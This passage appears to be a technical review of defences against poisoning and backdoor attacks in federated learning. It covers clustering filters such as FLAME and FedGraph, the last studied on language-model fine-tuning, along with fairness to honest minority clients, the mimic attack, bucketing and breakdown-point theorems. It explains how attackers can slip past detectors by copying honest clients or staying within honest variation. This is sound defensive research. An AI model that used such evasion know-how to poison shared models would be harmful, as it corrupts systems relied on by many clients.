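Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of attackers. The filter worked as long as attackers made up less than half of the clients, but at exactly half it accepted everyone. If honest clients and attackers form two equal groups, neither reaches N/2 + 1, so the only candidate in the merge tree is the whole population.

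### The case for discarding scattered clients

FLAME does better than k-means when most honest clients are similar and a few are not. Suppose 15 honest clients are at the origin, 1 honest client is far away at (0,−30), and the 4 attackers are at (8,3) as before. K-means with k = 2 gives the distant client its own cluster, because this reduces W the most. Keeping the larger cluster then admits all 4 attackers. FLAME keeps the dense group of 15 and discards the 4 attackers and the distant honest client.

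FLAME handles several kinds of attacker in the same way because it does not need them to form one cluster. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 100 clients, 40 of them attackers who planted one, two, four or eight different backdoors at once. The filter kept no attackers in any test, and its reported rates imply that it discarded only about 2 of the 60 honest clients.

Discarding honest clients may also do little harm. With no attackers present, models trained with FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy they had without it. But this test used device traffic, with a separate model for each type of device and that type's data divided among the clients. The remaining clients' data could therefore cover much of what was in the discarded clients' data. It could not do so if a discarded client had the only examples of a class.

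### FedGraph: a majority of similar roles

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps FLAME's two settings but runs HDBSCAN on three numbers per client instead of on the updates. The paper studies the fine-tuning of language models, and in its experiments the attackers' updates resemble one another more than the honest ones do. The server builds a graph that links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three numbers are how many links a client has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the graph.

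This can group very different honest clients together. In one example from the paper, six honest clients had no links, while each of the four attackers was linked to the other three. Because none of the honest clients resembled any other client, all six had the same description, (0, 0, 0), and formed a majority cluster.

The method works less well when honest clients form tight subgroups. If four of the six honest clients had similar data, they could each have three links, like the attackers. HDBSCAN might then put all eight in the majority cluster and discard the other two honest clients.

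The main tests had ten clients, four of them attackers. Chen and colleagues also varied min_samples, with these average results over five attacks:

| min_samples | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 95.5% | 2.33% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.00% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.67% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.34% |

The results get worse only when min_samples rises above 2, although the paper describes a gradual decline as it increases. The tiny difference between 1 and 2 amounts to one or two decisions about individual attackers. The attack success rate also rose from 0.2% at 2 to 6.8% at 4, mostly because one attack reached 25.8%.

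Detection falls as false positives rise because the majority cluster has a minimum size. With ten clients, six of them honest, the cluster needs at least six members. For every honest client the filter excludes, it must therefore include an attacker to reach six. A stricter density requirement makes HDBSCAN's clustering more conservative, but it does not make the detector safer here.

FLAME did much worse in the same setting, with an average detection rate of 15.9% and a false positive rate of 49.5%. At these rates, it kept about 3.0 honest clients and 3.4 attackers per round, so attackers were in the majority after filtering. Clipping and noise did not make up for the poor filtering this time. The attack success rate averaged 74% with FLAME and 68% with no defence.

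Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph under skew as well, using Dir(α) to give clients different mixes of short and long texts:

| Data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.1) | 85.3% | 5.0% |
| Dir(0.5) | 93.6% | 2.8% |
| Dir(10) | 98.3% | 1.0% |
| Dir(100) | 98.3% | 0.7% |
| IID | 91.8% | 3.0% |

Strong skew hurts detection, and the detection rate at Dir(0.1) was only 56% against one of the five attacks. But results are also worse with IID data than at Dir(10), so skew is not the only influence. Differences in text length between clients are also fairly mild, since a long request and a short one can call for the same kind of answer.

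### Treating the largest group as normal

*GShield* tries to learn what honest updates look like before any attack begins. It assumes that the first few rounds, 5 to 15 in the tests, contain no attackers. In each of these rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters with k-means, and takes the larger, denser one as the model of honest behavior. It records the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarity scores. In later rounds, it accepts a client only if its score is close enough to this mean.

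If all clients are honest during the safe period, as assumed, this includes those in the smaller cluster. K-means still separates them from the majority, and the paper describes their cluster as outliers and low-quality updates. The baseline therefore leaves out the clients whose data differ most, and the server may then reject them for the rest of training. The server could instead have used the safe period to record the full range of honest updates.

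The tests used 50 clients with Dir(0.5) data, and 5% to 25% of them were attackers that changed the labels of one class. On Fashion-MNIST with 25% attackers and five safe rounds, the final model recognised 92.3% of the images in that class under GShield, compared with 85.0% under FLAME. The paper's main measures are this rate and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Neither measures how many honest clients GShield discards.

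*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority cluster only as a first guess. Abacha and colleagues warn that with non-IID data this cluster may contain attackers, while the remaining clients often include honest ones. Their server therefore scores how well each client's update agrees with the average, combines the scores over several rounds, and uses them to remove suspicious members of the cluster and readmit some clients from outside it. They report false positive rates below 10% on every dataset, compared with 31–32% for the closest competitor that was similarly effective against attacks.

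The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its formulas for this correction readmit the clients with low scores. Whichever is intended, the cutoff for readmission is never above the median score of the clients outside the cluster, so unless scores are tied, only about half can return in a given round.

If the first step kept the 7 honest clients and 4 attackers from the population of twenty, at most 5 of the 9 honest clients outside could return. The server would still make partial use of the other 4. For each, it would swap in the most similar trusted client's version of the layers that differ most across clients, and give the result less weight in the average. If some members of their own group had returned, the swapped layers could preserve much of what the group had learned.

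## Honest minorities taken for attackers: the census, athletics and bank experiments

FedSurrogate readmits some honest clients after a majority filter has discarded them. Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*, instead tried to avoid discarding them. They object to a common rule that rejects updates too far from the average update, because it can reject honest clients whose data describe a minority of people. Rejecting these clients is unfair and produces a poorer model, which never learns from their data.

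Their alternative is to check whether the distant updates are close to one another. Several close together suggest a minority, while one far from all the others suggests an attacker.

### Three datasets with one attacker each

In each experiment, one attacker falsifies labels in data about a minority. The census model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker labels low-income Black people as high-income. The athletics model predicts whether a male Olympic athlete is at least 175 cm tall, and the attacker labels short South Asian athletes as tall. The paper's South Asian group also includes athletes from South-East Asia and Japan. The bank model predicts which customers will open a term deposit, and the attacker labels divorced customers who did not open one as having done so.

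| Dataset | Majority clients | Minority clients | Attackers | Minority records needed | Minority records available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 30 | 19 | 1 | 28,500 | 4,228 |
| Athletics | 60 | 29 | 1 | 43,500 | 7,851 |
| Bank | 30 | 19 | 1 | 28,500 | 5,207 |

The last two columns are inconsistent. Every honest client holds 1,500 records, so the minority clients need five to seven times as many records as exist. The majority clients in the census and bank experiments also need 45,000 records, but only about 41,000 and 40,000 are available, respectively. High-income Black people make up 55% of the census attacker's data, which would be 825 records if it also holds 1,500, but the whole dataset has only about 500 such people.

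Singh and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The most likely explanation is that clients shared records or held copies, which would make the minority clients more alike than real ones and easier to recognise as a group. Test records could also have appeared in the training data. A model trained on the pooled census data was correct for 87.3% of Black people, while the best federated model was correct for 97.8%. Singh and colleagues note that it is hard for federated learning to match pooled training when data are skewed, so overlapping records may account for part of the federated model's gain.

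### Microaggregation: clients declare who they are

The first remedy compares minority clients with one another instead of with the majority. It adapts microaggregation, which statistics offices use to hide individuals in published data by replacing similar records with their average.

1. Each minority client publishes attributes such as sex, age group and ethnicity under a pseudonym.
2. The server groups clients with similar attributes, at least k to a group. It puts the client furthest from the average together with its k − 1 nearest neighbours, does the same for the client furthest from that one, and repeats this with the rest.
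3. Within each group, it measures how far each update is from the group's average. It then finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of these distances.
4. It discards any client whose distance is below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁).

Singh and colleagues got their best results with k = 3, but this rule can never remove a member from a group of three. Suppose two clients send the same update and a third sends one that is 9 away. The group's average is 3 from the pair and 6 from the third client. With the usual quartile calculation, Q₁ is 3, Q₃ is 4.5 and the upper limit is 6.75, so the third client stays. Moving that client further away raises the limit in proportion.

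The grouping procedure makes groups of exactly three until only a few clients remain. The 29 South Asian clients and the attacker form ten such groups, so the rule cannot discard any of them. Yet the paper reports that microaggregation discarded 213 minority updates on this dataset. The experiment must have used another value of k or a program that differs from the published procedure.

Accuracy fell when k rose from 3 to 5, and Singh and colleagues suggest that larger groups lose information. k = 3 may also have done well because it discarded almost no clients, and one attacker among 50 or 90 clients did little damage.

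Declaring attributes also reduces privacy. Clients join federated learning to keep such data to themselves, but here the server and the other clients see each declaration. Microaggregation normally protects people by grouping them and then replacing the original values with averages. This remedy only does the grouping and publishes the original values. Clients that declare nothing lose the remedy's protection against being mistaken for attackers.

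Attackers can also lie about their attributes, because the server can't check what clients declare. If k attackers declare the same rare combination of attributes, they can form their own group, and their similar updates will all be close to its average. Singh and colleagues advise choosing k large enough to make collusion on that scale unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with k = 3.

### A Gaussian mixture with a cut-off

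The second remedy works without declarations. It treats the updates as random draws from a mixture of K bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, so that a minority can have a distribution of its own. Distribution k has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ, which describes its spread. An algorithm called expectation-maximization estimates them by alternating two steps. It calculates how probable it is that each update belongs to each distribution, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the distributions. The server scores each update δ by its log-likelihood:

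ℓ(δ) = log Σₖ πₖ N(δ; μₖ, Cₖ)

It discards updates whose log-likelihood is below a cut-off, which was −20,000 in the experiments. This value does not apply generally, because log-likelihoods depend on how many parameters the network has.

Choosing K is no easier. Singh and colleagues suggest varying K until the results are useful, but a server that does not know which clients are attackers cannot tell which results are useful. In their experiments they used K = 3, chosen with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Like the gap statistic, this criterion only estimates the number of groups.

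In the population of twenty clients, K = 3 gives the four attackers their own distribution. They lie at its centre, so they score about as well as honest clients and the detector keeps them. With K = 2, the attackers share a distribution with the seven honest clients at (10,0) and score only about 0.6 lower, so only a cut-off within that gap would separate them.

A lone attacker might escape detection in the same way. Each of the three experiments has a majority, a minority and an attacker, so fitting three distributions leaves one for the attacker. A distribution centred on a single update is extremely narrow, which gives that update a very high likelihood.

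*FedPCA* (2025) also fits three Gaussian distributions but matches each one to a type of client. Each client reports the model's loss on its data and how varied those data are. Clients with common data have low loss and high variety, those with rare data have high loss and low variety, and those with wrong labels have higher loss than expected for their variety. This can help with honest labelling mistakes, but an attacker could report false values.

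### DBSCAN: discard only isolated clients

The third remedy uses DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm with two settings, a radius (Eps) and a minimum number of points (minPts). A client is a core point if at least minPts clients, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, as do any other clients within the radius of a core point. The server discards only the remaining clients, which are classed as noise. Unlike FLAME, the server accepts every cluster, however small.

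In the population of twenty, the attackers are 3.6 from one honest group and 8.5 from the other, which shows how much the result depends on the two settings.

| minPts | Radius below 3.6 | Radius from 3.6 to 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Discards nobody | Discards nobody |
| 5 to 7 | Discards the 4 attackers | Discards nobody |
| 8 or 9 | Discards the 4 attackers and 7 honest clients | Discards nobody |
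| 10 or 11 | Discards everyone | Discards 9 honest clients, keeps all attackers |

The middle column applies only if the radius still covers each tight group. If the radius is smaller than the gaps between clients in a group, DBSCAN discards every client at any of these values of minPts.

With minPts at 4, the attackers form their own cluster and the server accepts them. To catch them, minPts must be larger than the number of attackers but no larger than the smallest honest group. The radius must also be small enough to separate the attackers from honest clients. Here only minPts values of 5, 6 and 7 would work, and the server would have to know the group sizes to choose one.

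Choosing minPts is easy when there is only one attacker. In the census experiment, any value from 2 to 19 can separate the attacker from the 19 minority clients. If 19 attackers sent similar updates, no value would work. Singh and colleagues left colluding attackers for future work.

They tried radii of 0.5, 3 and 5. For minPts they tried 5, 15 and 28 on the census data, and 5, 18 and 34 on the other two datasets. A value of 34 is larger than either honest group in the bank experiment, so all those clients count as noise unless the radius reaches from one group to the other. They took the larger settings from a published selection procedure, but the best results came from a radius of 0.5 and a minPts of 5, the defaults in the software library they used.

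### How many honest updates the remedies saved

Singh and colleagues counted the minority clients' honest updates that each method discarded over 100 rounds. All clients take part in every round, so 19 minority clients send 1,900 updates and 29 send 2,900. Dividing the counts by these totals gives the false positive rate among minority clients:

| Dataset | Distance rule | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
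|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 9.6% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Athletics | 13.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Bank | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% |

The distance rule here is the quartile rule from step 4 above, applied to all clients at once. The remedies avoided between 28% and 45% of its wrongful rejections. They also improved the model for both groups. The next table gives the accuracy for minority and majority clients, in percent, with two local training steps per round and each method's best settings:

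| Dataset | Distance rule | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 91.3 / 93.6 | 95.9 / 98.7 | 95.8 / 97.6 | 97.8 / 96.4 |
| Athletics | 94.0 / 95.9 | 96.9 / 99.8 | 95.9 / 97.7 | 96.0 / 96.9 |
| Bank | 91.6 / 93.9 | 97.4 / 98.9 | 95.5 / 96.7 | 96.4 / 97.6 |

Microaggregation discarded the fewest minority updates, but it widened the accuracy gap between the groups on the census and athletics data. Poor settings could also undo the benefit of DBSCAN. With a radius of 5, a minPts of 34 and five local steps, accuracy for the South Asian clients was 89.5% under DBSCAN, compared with 92.8% under the distance rule.

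These results are weaker evidence of discrimination than they appear. The paper also reports that, for the distance rule with two local steps, the rate of wrongful rejection differs by only 2 to 3 percentage points between minority and majority clients on each dataset. If this describes the same runs as the counts, the rule rejected honest majority clients nearly as often as honest minority clients.

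The sizes of the groups could explain this. Minority clients make up 38% of clients in two experiments and 32% in the third. If they are further from the average than majority clients are, Q₃ is the distance of a minority client, so the upper limit lies beyond much of the group. With 12 honest clients at one point, 8 at another and no attackers, the rule discards nobody, but if the groups have 18 and 2 members, it discards both minority clients. Black people make up only 9% of the census records, so a simulation with a similar share of minority clients might have shown much more harm.

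A more serious gap is that the paper reports false positive rates but no detection rate. It does report accuracy on the attacker's data, which was about 80% in the athletics experiment, but does not say which labels the test used. Every record in that data is labelled "tall", and three quarters of those labels are false. If the test used the attacker's labels, 80% would mean that the attack had largely succeeded. If it used the true labels, 80% would mean only that the model did worse on this client's data than on others'.

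An accuracy figure also combines the damage from an attack with the loss from discarding honest data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) aims to separate these two effects for hospitals.

### Rare data and Krum

The distance rule was the only existing detector in the comparison, although Singh and colleagues also describe Krum, one of the best-known defences. Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and uses only the best-scoring one, while Multi-Krum keeps several.

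*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested Krum and Multi-Krum with 200 clients, ten of them in each round, and an attacker that labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Ten honest clients had correctly labelled Southwest photos. Krum never selected an update from these ten, though random selection would have picked one about once every 20 rounds. Multi-Krum accepted their updates only when several of them were in the same round, which happens in about 8% of rounds if the draw is random. DBSCAN likewise accepts an unusual client only when similar clients are present.

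In another test, 90 clients had random shares of CIFAR-10, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photos of WOW Airlines planes. The Krum defence kept out the attacker but also rejected this client, and the model did poorly on those planes. Without a defence, the model learned from the extra photos but also learned the attacker's backdoor.

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, reduced the problem to six honest clients and no attacker. The model has to detect whether at least one of two switches is on. Five clients have examples with only the first switch on, and the sixth has the only examples with just the second switch on. Both Krum and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, rejected the sixth client. Accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 50%, but accuracy over all the data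 was still 92%.

They argue that no detector can solve this by looking for unusual updates. Suppose the task were to report the state of the first switch alone. The five clients' labels would still be correct, but the sixth client's would now be false. All six updates would be the same as before, so a detector that sees only updates must either accept the sixth client in both cases or reject it in both.

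This proves that some mistakes are unavoidable, though not that they are common. When Rance and Svoboda divided census data randomly among ten clients, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by only 0.53 percentage points under Krum and 1.95 under the trimmed mean.

### Giving the server some data of its own

The switch argument does not apply if the server has labelled examples of its own. In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use such examples to score each client's model class by class, and give more weight to clients that improve the classes where the shared model is weak. They criticise defences that remove a fixed number of clients per round, because clients with unique data may never take part.

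In one test, 70% of clients had no examples of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero under most methods, including FedProx, but FedVal learned them. FedProx discards no clients, so a minority's data can have too little influence even without a detector.

On FEMNIST, most of the robust methods treated the classes more evenly than plain averaging did. Accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest characters in that dataset, was 32% with averaging and 53% with FedVal. On census data, FedVal raised the share of high earners that the model recognised in small ethnic groups from 19% to 50%. For this test, FedVal's score also compared the groups directly, so the server needed examples that identified people's ethnicity. Valadi and colleagues did not measure how often each defence rejected honest clients from these groups.

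Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did count false positives for a group of disadvantaged clients. They study a fairer kind of federated learning in which each client multiplies its update by its loss, so clients for whom the model works badly have more influence. This makes honest clients with unusual data send large updates, which a filter on update size can mistake for attacks. Their method, FUSE, uses 20 labelled examples per class and checks whether an update could come from some mixture of the classes and whether its size is plausible.

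Each round had ten honest clients and four attackers, and the server could reject up to four updates. The table shows the share of updates each method rejected, first among honest updates in the highest-loss fifth and then among attackers' updates. H-nobs filters updates by size, and BOBA looks for class mixtures without allowing for the fairness weights.

| Dataset | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
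| CIFAR-10 | 35% / 63% | 0.3% / 27% | 0.2% / 99% |
| MNIST | 36% / 61% | 6% / 37% | 2% / 96% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 24% / 66% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 99.8% |
| AGNews (news texts) | 22% / 69% | 0% / 30% | 10% / 86% |

If H-nobs always used its four rejections, it rejected about 13% to 16% of all honest updates, so it rejected the highest-loss clients' updates roughly twice as often as the average honest client's. Under the worst attack on MNIST, H-nobs rejected 92% of the highest-loss clients' updates. BOBA rejected few of these clients' updates, mostly because it rejected few updates of any kind.

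FUSE did much better on both measures, but it failed against one attack on the news texts, where it caught no attackers and rejected 68% of the highest-loss honest updates. It also depends on a good estimate of the number of attackers. In a test on MNIST, Sun and colleagues removed all four attackers but left the server's allowance for attackers at four. Accuracy hardly changed, but the server used the spare rejections on honest clients. In the worst case, the share of the honest clients' fairness weight that passed the filter fell from 84% to 61%.

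In systems that reward clients for useful contributions, a rejected client can lose rewards as well as influence on the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that such reward schemes can punish honest clients merely because their data are different.

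## Attackers who resemble an honest subgroup, and how many can be tolerated

A detector that judges clients by their distance from the centre works only if the attackers lie further out than the honest clients, and in the population of twenty clients they don't. The honest average is at (4.4, 0). The 9 honest clients at the origin are 4.4 away from it, the 4 attackers at (8, 3) are 4.7 away, and the 7 honest clients at (10, 0) are 5.6 away. Even if the server knew the honest average, any circle around it that included those 7 clients would also include the attackers.

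With IID data, an attacker who stays among the honest updates can hardly move the average. Skew spreads the honest updates out, so an attacker can move the average further while staying among them. The attacker can do this in every round, and small pushes in the same direction add up over hundreds of rounds.

Adding a second test to a distance check helps only against attackers who fail the second test. Tripathi and colleagues' method, SpectralKrum, uses the model's past changes to estimate the few directions in which training normally moves. It applies Krum within those directions, then discards updates with an unusually large component outside them. On CIFAR-10 with Dir(0.1), SpectralKrum worked well against some attacks but had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when attackers flipped labels or kept their updates within the honest variation. Ordinary Krum averaged only 26% to 28%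 accuracy across the attacks.

Clustering can still isolate attackers in the middle of the honest clients if the attackers keep some distance from every honest group, but they don't have to keep that distance.

### Copying an honest client

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe an attack they call mimic, in which all the attackers send the same update as one honest client. Each copy is a plausible update, so no test of individual updates can reject the copies and accept the original. The repetition does harm by giving one client's data too much influence. The attackers need to know what the honest client sends, and Karimireddy and colleagues allow for attackers who know everything about the other clients.

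Suppose the four attackers copy an honest client at (10,0). That group then has 11 of the 20 clients, so a detector that keeps the largest cluster, or one that keeps a majority cluster, will keep it and discard the 9 honest clients at the origin. Every update it keeps is correct, but their average is (10,0), which is 5.6 from the honest average. Without a detector, the copies would have moved the average by only 1.1. A server could keep only one of any identical updates, but this would stop only exact copies.

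The experiments used handwritten digits and 25 clients, 5 of them attackers. In the skewed version, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by label and divided them evenly among the 20 honest clients, so most clients had a single digit. They tested robust averaging rules instead of clustering detectors. Besides Krum, these were:

- the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter
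- the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates
- centred clipping, which starts from a guess of the average and limits how far any one update can pull away from it

The table gives the model's accuracy under the mimic attack, in percent. The last column shows accuracy with the paper's remedy, which first averages the updates in random pairs.

| Rule | IID data | Sorted by label | Sorted by label, random pairs |
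|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Plain averaging did best on the sorted data because copying only changes the clients' weights in the average. The copied client's weight rises from 5% to 24%, and every other honest client's falls from 5% to 4%, so the model still learns from all ten digits. Krum uses a single update per round and can leave out most digits. However, averaging is not a general defence, because one attacker can ruin it by sending a huge update.

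The same rules can fail without any attackers. If just over half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the true average is close to 0, but both medians and Krum return +1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with sorted digits in which the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The test images had the same imbalance, and the three most common digits made up about 88% of them. The three lower scores are therefore consistent with a model that has learned only two or three digits.

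Mimic is still hard to defend against. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) compared five attacks, and a version of mimic was often the most damaging, even when the server mixed updates before applying a robust rule.

### Mixing updates, and what it costs

The remedy in the last column is bucketing. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, groups them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and passes only the averages to the robust rule. If one client in a bucket has sevens and another has threes, the bucket's average is useful for both digits. Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, so the rule is less likely to ignore a whole group. Without attackers, buckets of two raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy on the imbalanced digits from 80.4% to 95.6%.

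The drawback is that one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. When 20 clients, 4 of them attackers, are randomly paired into ten buckets, the attackers spoil 4 buckets in 69% of shuffles. Their share then doubles, from 20% of clients to 40% of buckets. Buckets of three leave only seven buckets, and the attackers spoil 4 of those, a majority, in 47% of shuffles.

Larger buckets thus make honest inputs more alike but reduce the number of attackers the server can tolerate. Karimireddy and colleagues prove guarantees for the two medians when attackers are in fewer than half of the buckets, and for Krum when they are in fewer than a quarter. With buckets of two, the tolerable share of attackers falls to a quarter for the medians and an eighth for Krum. In the mimic experiment, 20% of clients were attackers, which is above Krum's limit and may be why Krum still reached only 53%.

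Bucketing also depends on how the clients are shuffled. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that it reduces the differences between clients only on average over many shuffles. If a shuffle happens to pair clients with similar data, the buckets are as far apart as the clients were. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no random step. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server allows for.

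In the population of twenty, with f = 4, this moves the 9 clients at the origin to (3.9, 0.8) and everyone else to (6.4, 0.8). The gap between the honest groups shrinks from 10 to 2.5. The coordinate-wise median is 2.1 from the honest average, compared with 3.6 without mixing. But the attackers now contribute to every mixed update, so the server has limited their influence without identifying them.

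### Measuring how much honest clients differ

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable, using the same kind of argument as Rance and Svoboda's example of the two switches. The minimum error grows with the attackers' share and with the spread of the honest updates, but the proof does not settle whether a server can cope with every share below one half.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that it cannot. Their result uses each client's loss, Lᵢ(θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits that client's data. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a client that takes one training step sends an update in the opposite direction. Let L(θ) be the average loss of the honest clients. They satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ:

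average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The left side is the spread of the honest clients' gradients. At the best model for the honest clients as a whole, ∇L(θ) is zero, so G² limits the spread there. B² limits how quickly the spread can grow as the average gradient gets larger.

Earlier work mostly used G alone, which fails even for simple problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest clients and one parameter, in which the first client's gradient is θ and the second's is 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4. No fixed G² bounds this spread for every θ. But the spread always equals the square of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B² = 1 describe it exactly.

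### The breakdown point

The theorem covers problems where the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least μ everywhere and no more than some fixed maximum. It also assumes that G is above zero and that fewer than half of the clients are attackers. Let ε be the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee, meaning the most by which its model's average honest loss can exceed the lowest possible value. A guarantee is possible only if

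f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and the excess loss then satisfies

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f)

The breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), so an honest majority is enough only if B = 0. The table applies the theorem to 20 clients, with μ = G = 1.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers among 20 clients | Minimum ε with 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.125 |
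| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | No guarantee |

At B² = 2, one more attacker would remove the guarantee, and the minimum error is three times as high as at B² = 0. At B² = 3, the 4 attackers reach the breakdown point and can make the error arbitrarily large.

The proof constructs a set of clients that the server can interpret in two ways. With 20 clients, 4 attackers and a model with one parameter, it uses three groups:

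- 4 clients with a steep loss that is lowest at z
- 12 clients with an almost flat loss that is lowest at 0
- 4 clients with a steep loss that is lowest at 0

In one scenario, the last four clients are attackers. The 12 clients with flat losses have nearly the same loss whichever model they get, so the best model for the honest clients is close to z. In the other scenario, the first four clients are attackers and the best model is 0. The server receives the same information in both scenarios, so it has to return the same model.

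Suppose z is 10, the steep losses have curvature 4, and the flat losses have curvature 1/2400. The best compromise is a model at 5, which has an excess loss of about 12.5 in either scenario. If z is 100 and the flat losses are even flatter, the best compromise has an excess loss of about 1,250.

Only the dissimilarity condition can stop z from moving further away. In the first scenario, nearly all of the honest gradient comes from f of the n − f honest clients. If those f clients have the same gradient and the others have zero gradient, the spread is (n − 2f)/f times the square of the average gradient, which is 12/4 = 3 times here. If B² is at least this large, the condition allows the other 12 clients' losses to be as flat as the proof requires, and z can be arbitrarily far away. The inequality (n − 2f)/f ≤ B² is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

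The guarantee therefore no longer holds once there are as many attackers as clients in an honest group that could be the only one with much left to learn. If there are g equal honest groups and one of them could account for the whole gradient, B² is at least g − 1, so the breakdown point is at most 1/(g+1). At that share, there are as many attackers as clients in each honest group, which matches the earlier calculation for the largest-cluster rule.

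Allouah and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly achievable. They measure a rule's robustness by a number κ, such that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest spread, whichever clients are honest. Gradient descent with such a rule has a guarantee if κB² < 1. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which turns this condition into f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and gives a final error of at most four times the theorem's minimum. They knew of no rule that reaches this κ exactly, but nearest-neighbour mixing combined with several standard rules comes within a constant factor of it, so it has a guarantee only up to a somewhat lower share of attackers.

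### Testing the limit on digits

Allouah and colleagues looked for a breakdown point in practice by training a simple classifier on handwritten digits, with 10 honest clients that each held a single digit and 1 to 9 attackers that reversed the direction of their gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, although the failure point is slightly below a quarter according to the paper's appendix. With 10 honest clients, 3 attackers are 23% of the total and 4 are 29%.

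This confirms that training can fail when well under half of the clients are attackers. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula. A breakdown point of 1/4 corresponds to B² = 2, but Allouah and colleagues did not measure B independently to check whether it predicted the failure. They also tried only one attack here, and all four rules used the same mixing step, so another algorithm might have tolerated more attackers.

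Extreme differences between clients do not always lower the limit on attackers this far. In one regression experiment, seven of the ten clients were honest and had one data point each, and the other three (30%) were attackers. Training still converged under four kinds of attack, including mimic.

### What can get round the theorem

No clustering algorithm can solve this problem if the goal is to minimise the honest clients' average loss, because its input would be the same in both scenarios. This applies to K-means and HDBSCAN, even with a perfect choice of k. Knowing every client's full loss function would not help either. Neural networks have more complicated losses than the bowl-shaped ones in the proof, but an algorithm guaranteed to work for all losses must also work for the bowl-shaped ones.

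But the theorem is a worst-case result. For each B, some set of clients defeats the algorithm, though real clients may look nothing like the three groups in the proof. If the attack is clumsy, a server may do well even when attackers exceed the limit. A particular detector can also fail below the limit, since the theorem does not guarantee that every method works there.

The server can use outside information to tell the two scenarios apart. If it knew that at least one of the four clients at z was honest, it could rule out the scenario in which all four are attackers. EnCAgg's known honest clients and FedVal's labelled examples can both provide such information.

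A large enough model may also avoid the conflict. If one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, all their gradients are zero at that model, so G = 0 and the two scenarios have the same answer. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, provided that B² < 1/(60cβ), where c measures the quality of the robust rule. With 20% attackers (β = 0.2) and c = 1, B² must be below 0.083. They also found that B² fell as they made their network wider.

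These results concern average honest loss, which may barely change when an attacker plants a backdoor. A model that can fit every honest client may also be able to fit the backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues do not address backdoors, which they call an open problem.

Instead of seeking the lowest average loss, the server could also train separate models for different groups, or merely try to keep each round's result near the honest updates. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) study the second goal in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*. Their strict version requires the result to lie in the smallest ball that contains all honest updates. When there are many parameters, even a small share of attackers can make this impossible. If the ball's radius may be up to √2 times as large, an honest majority is enough.

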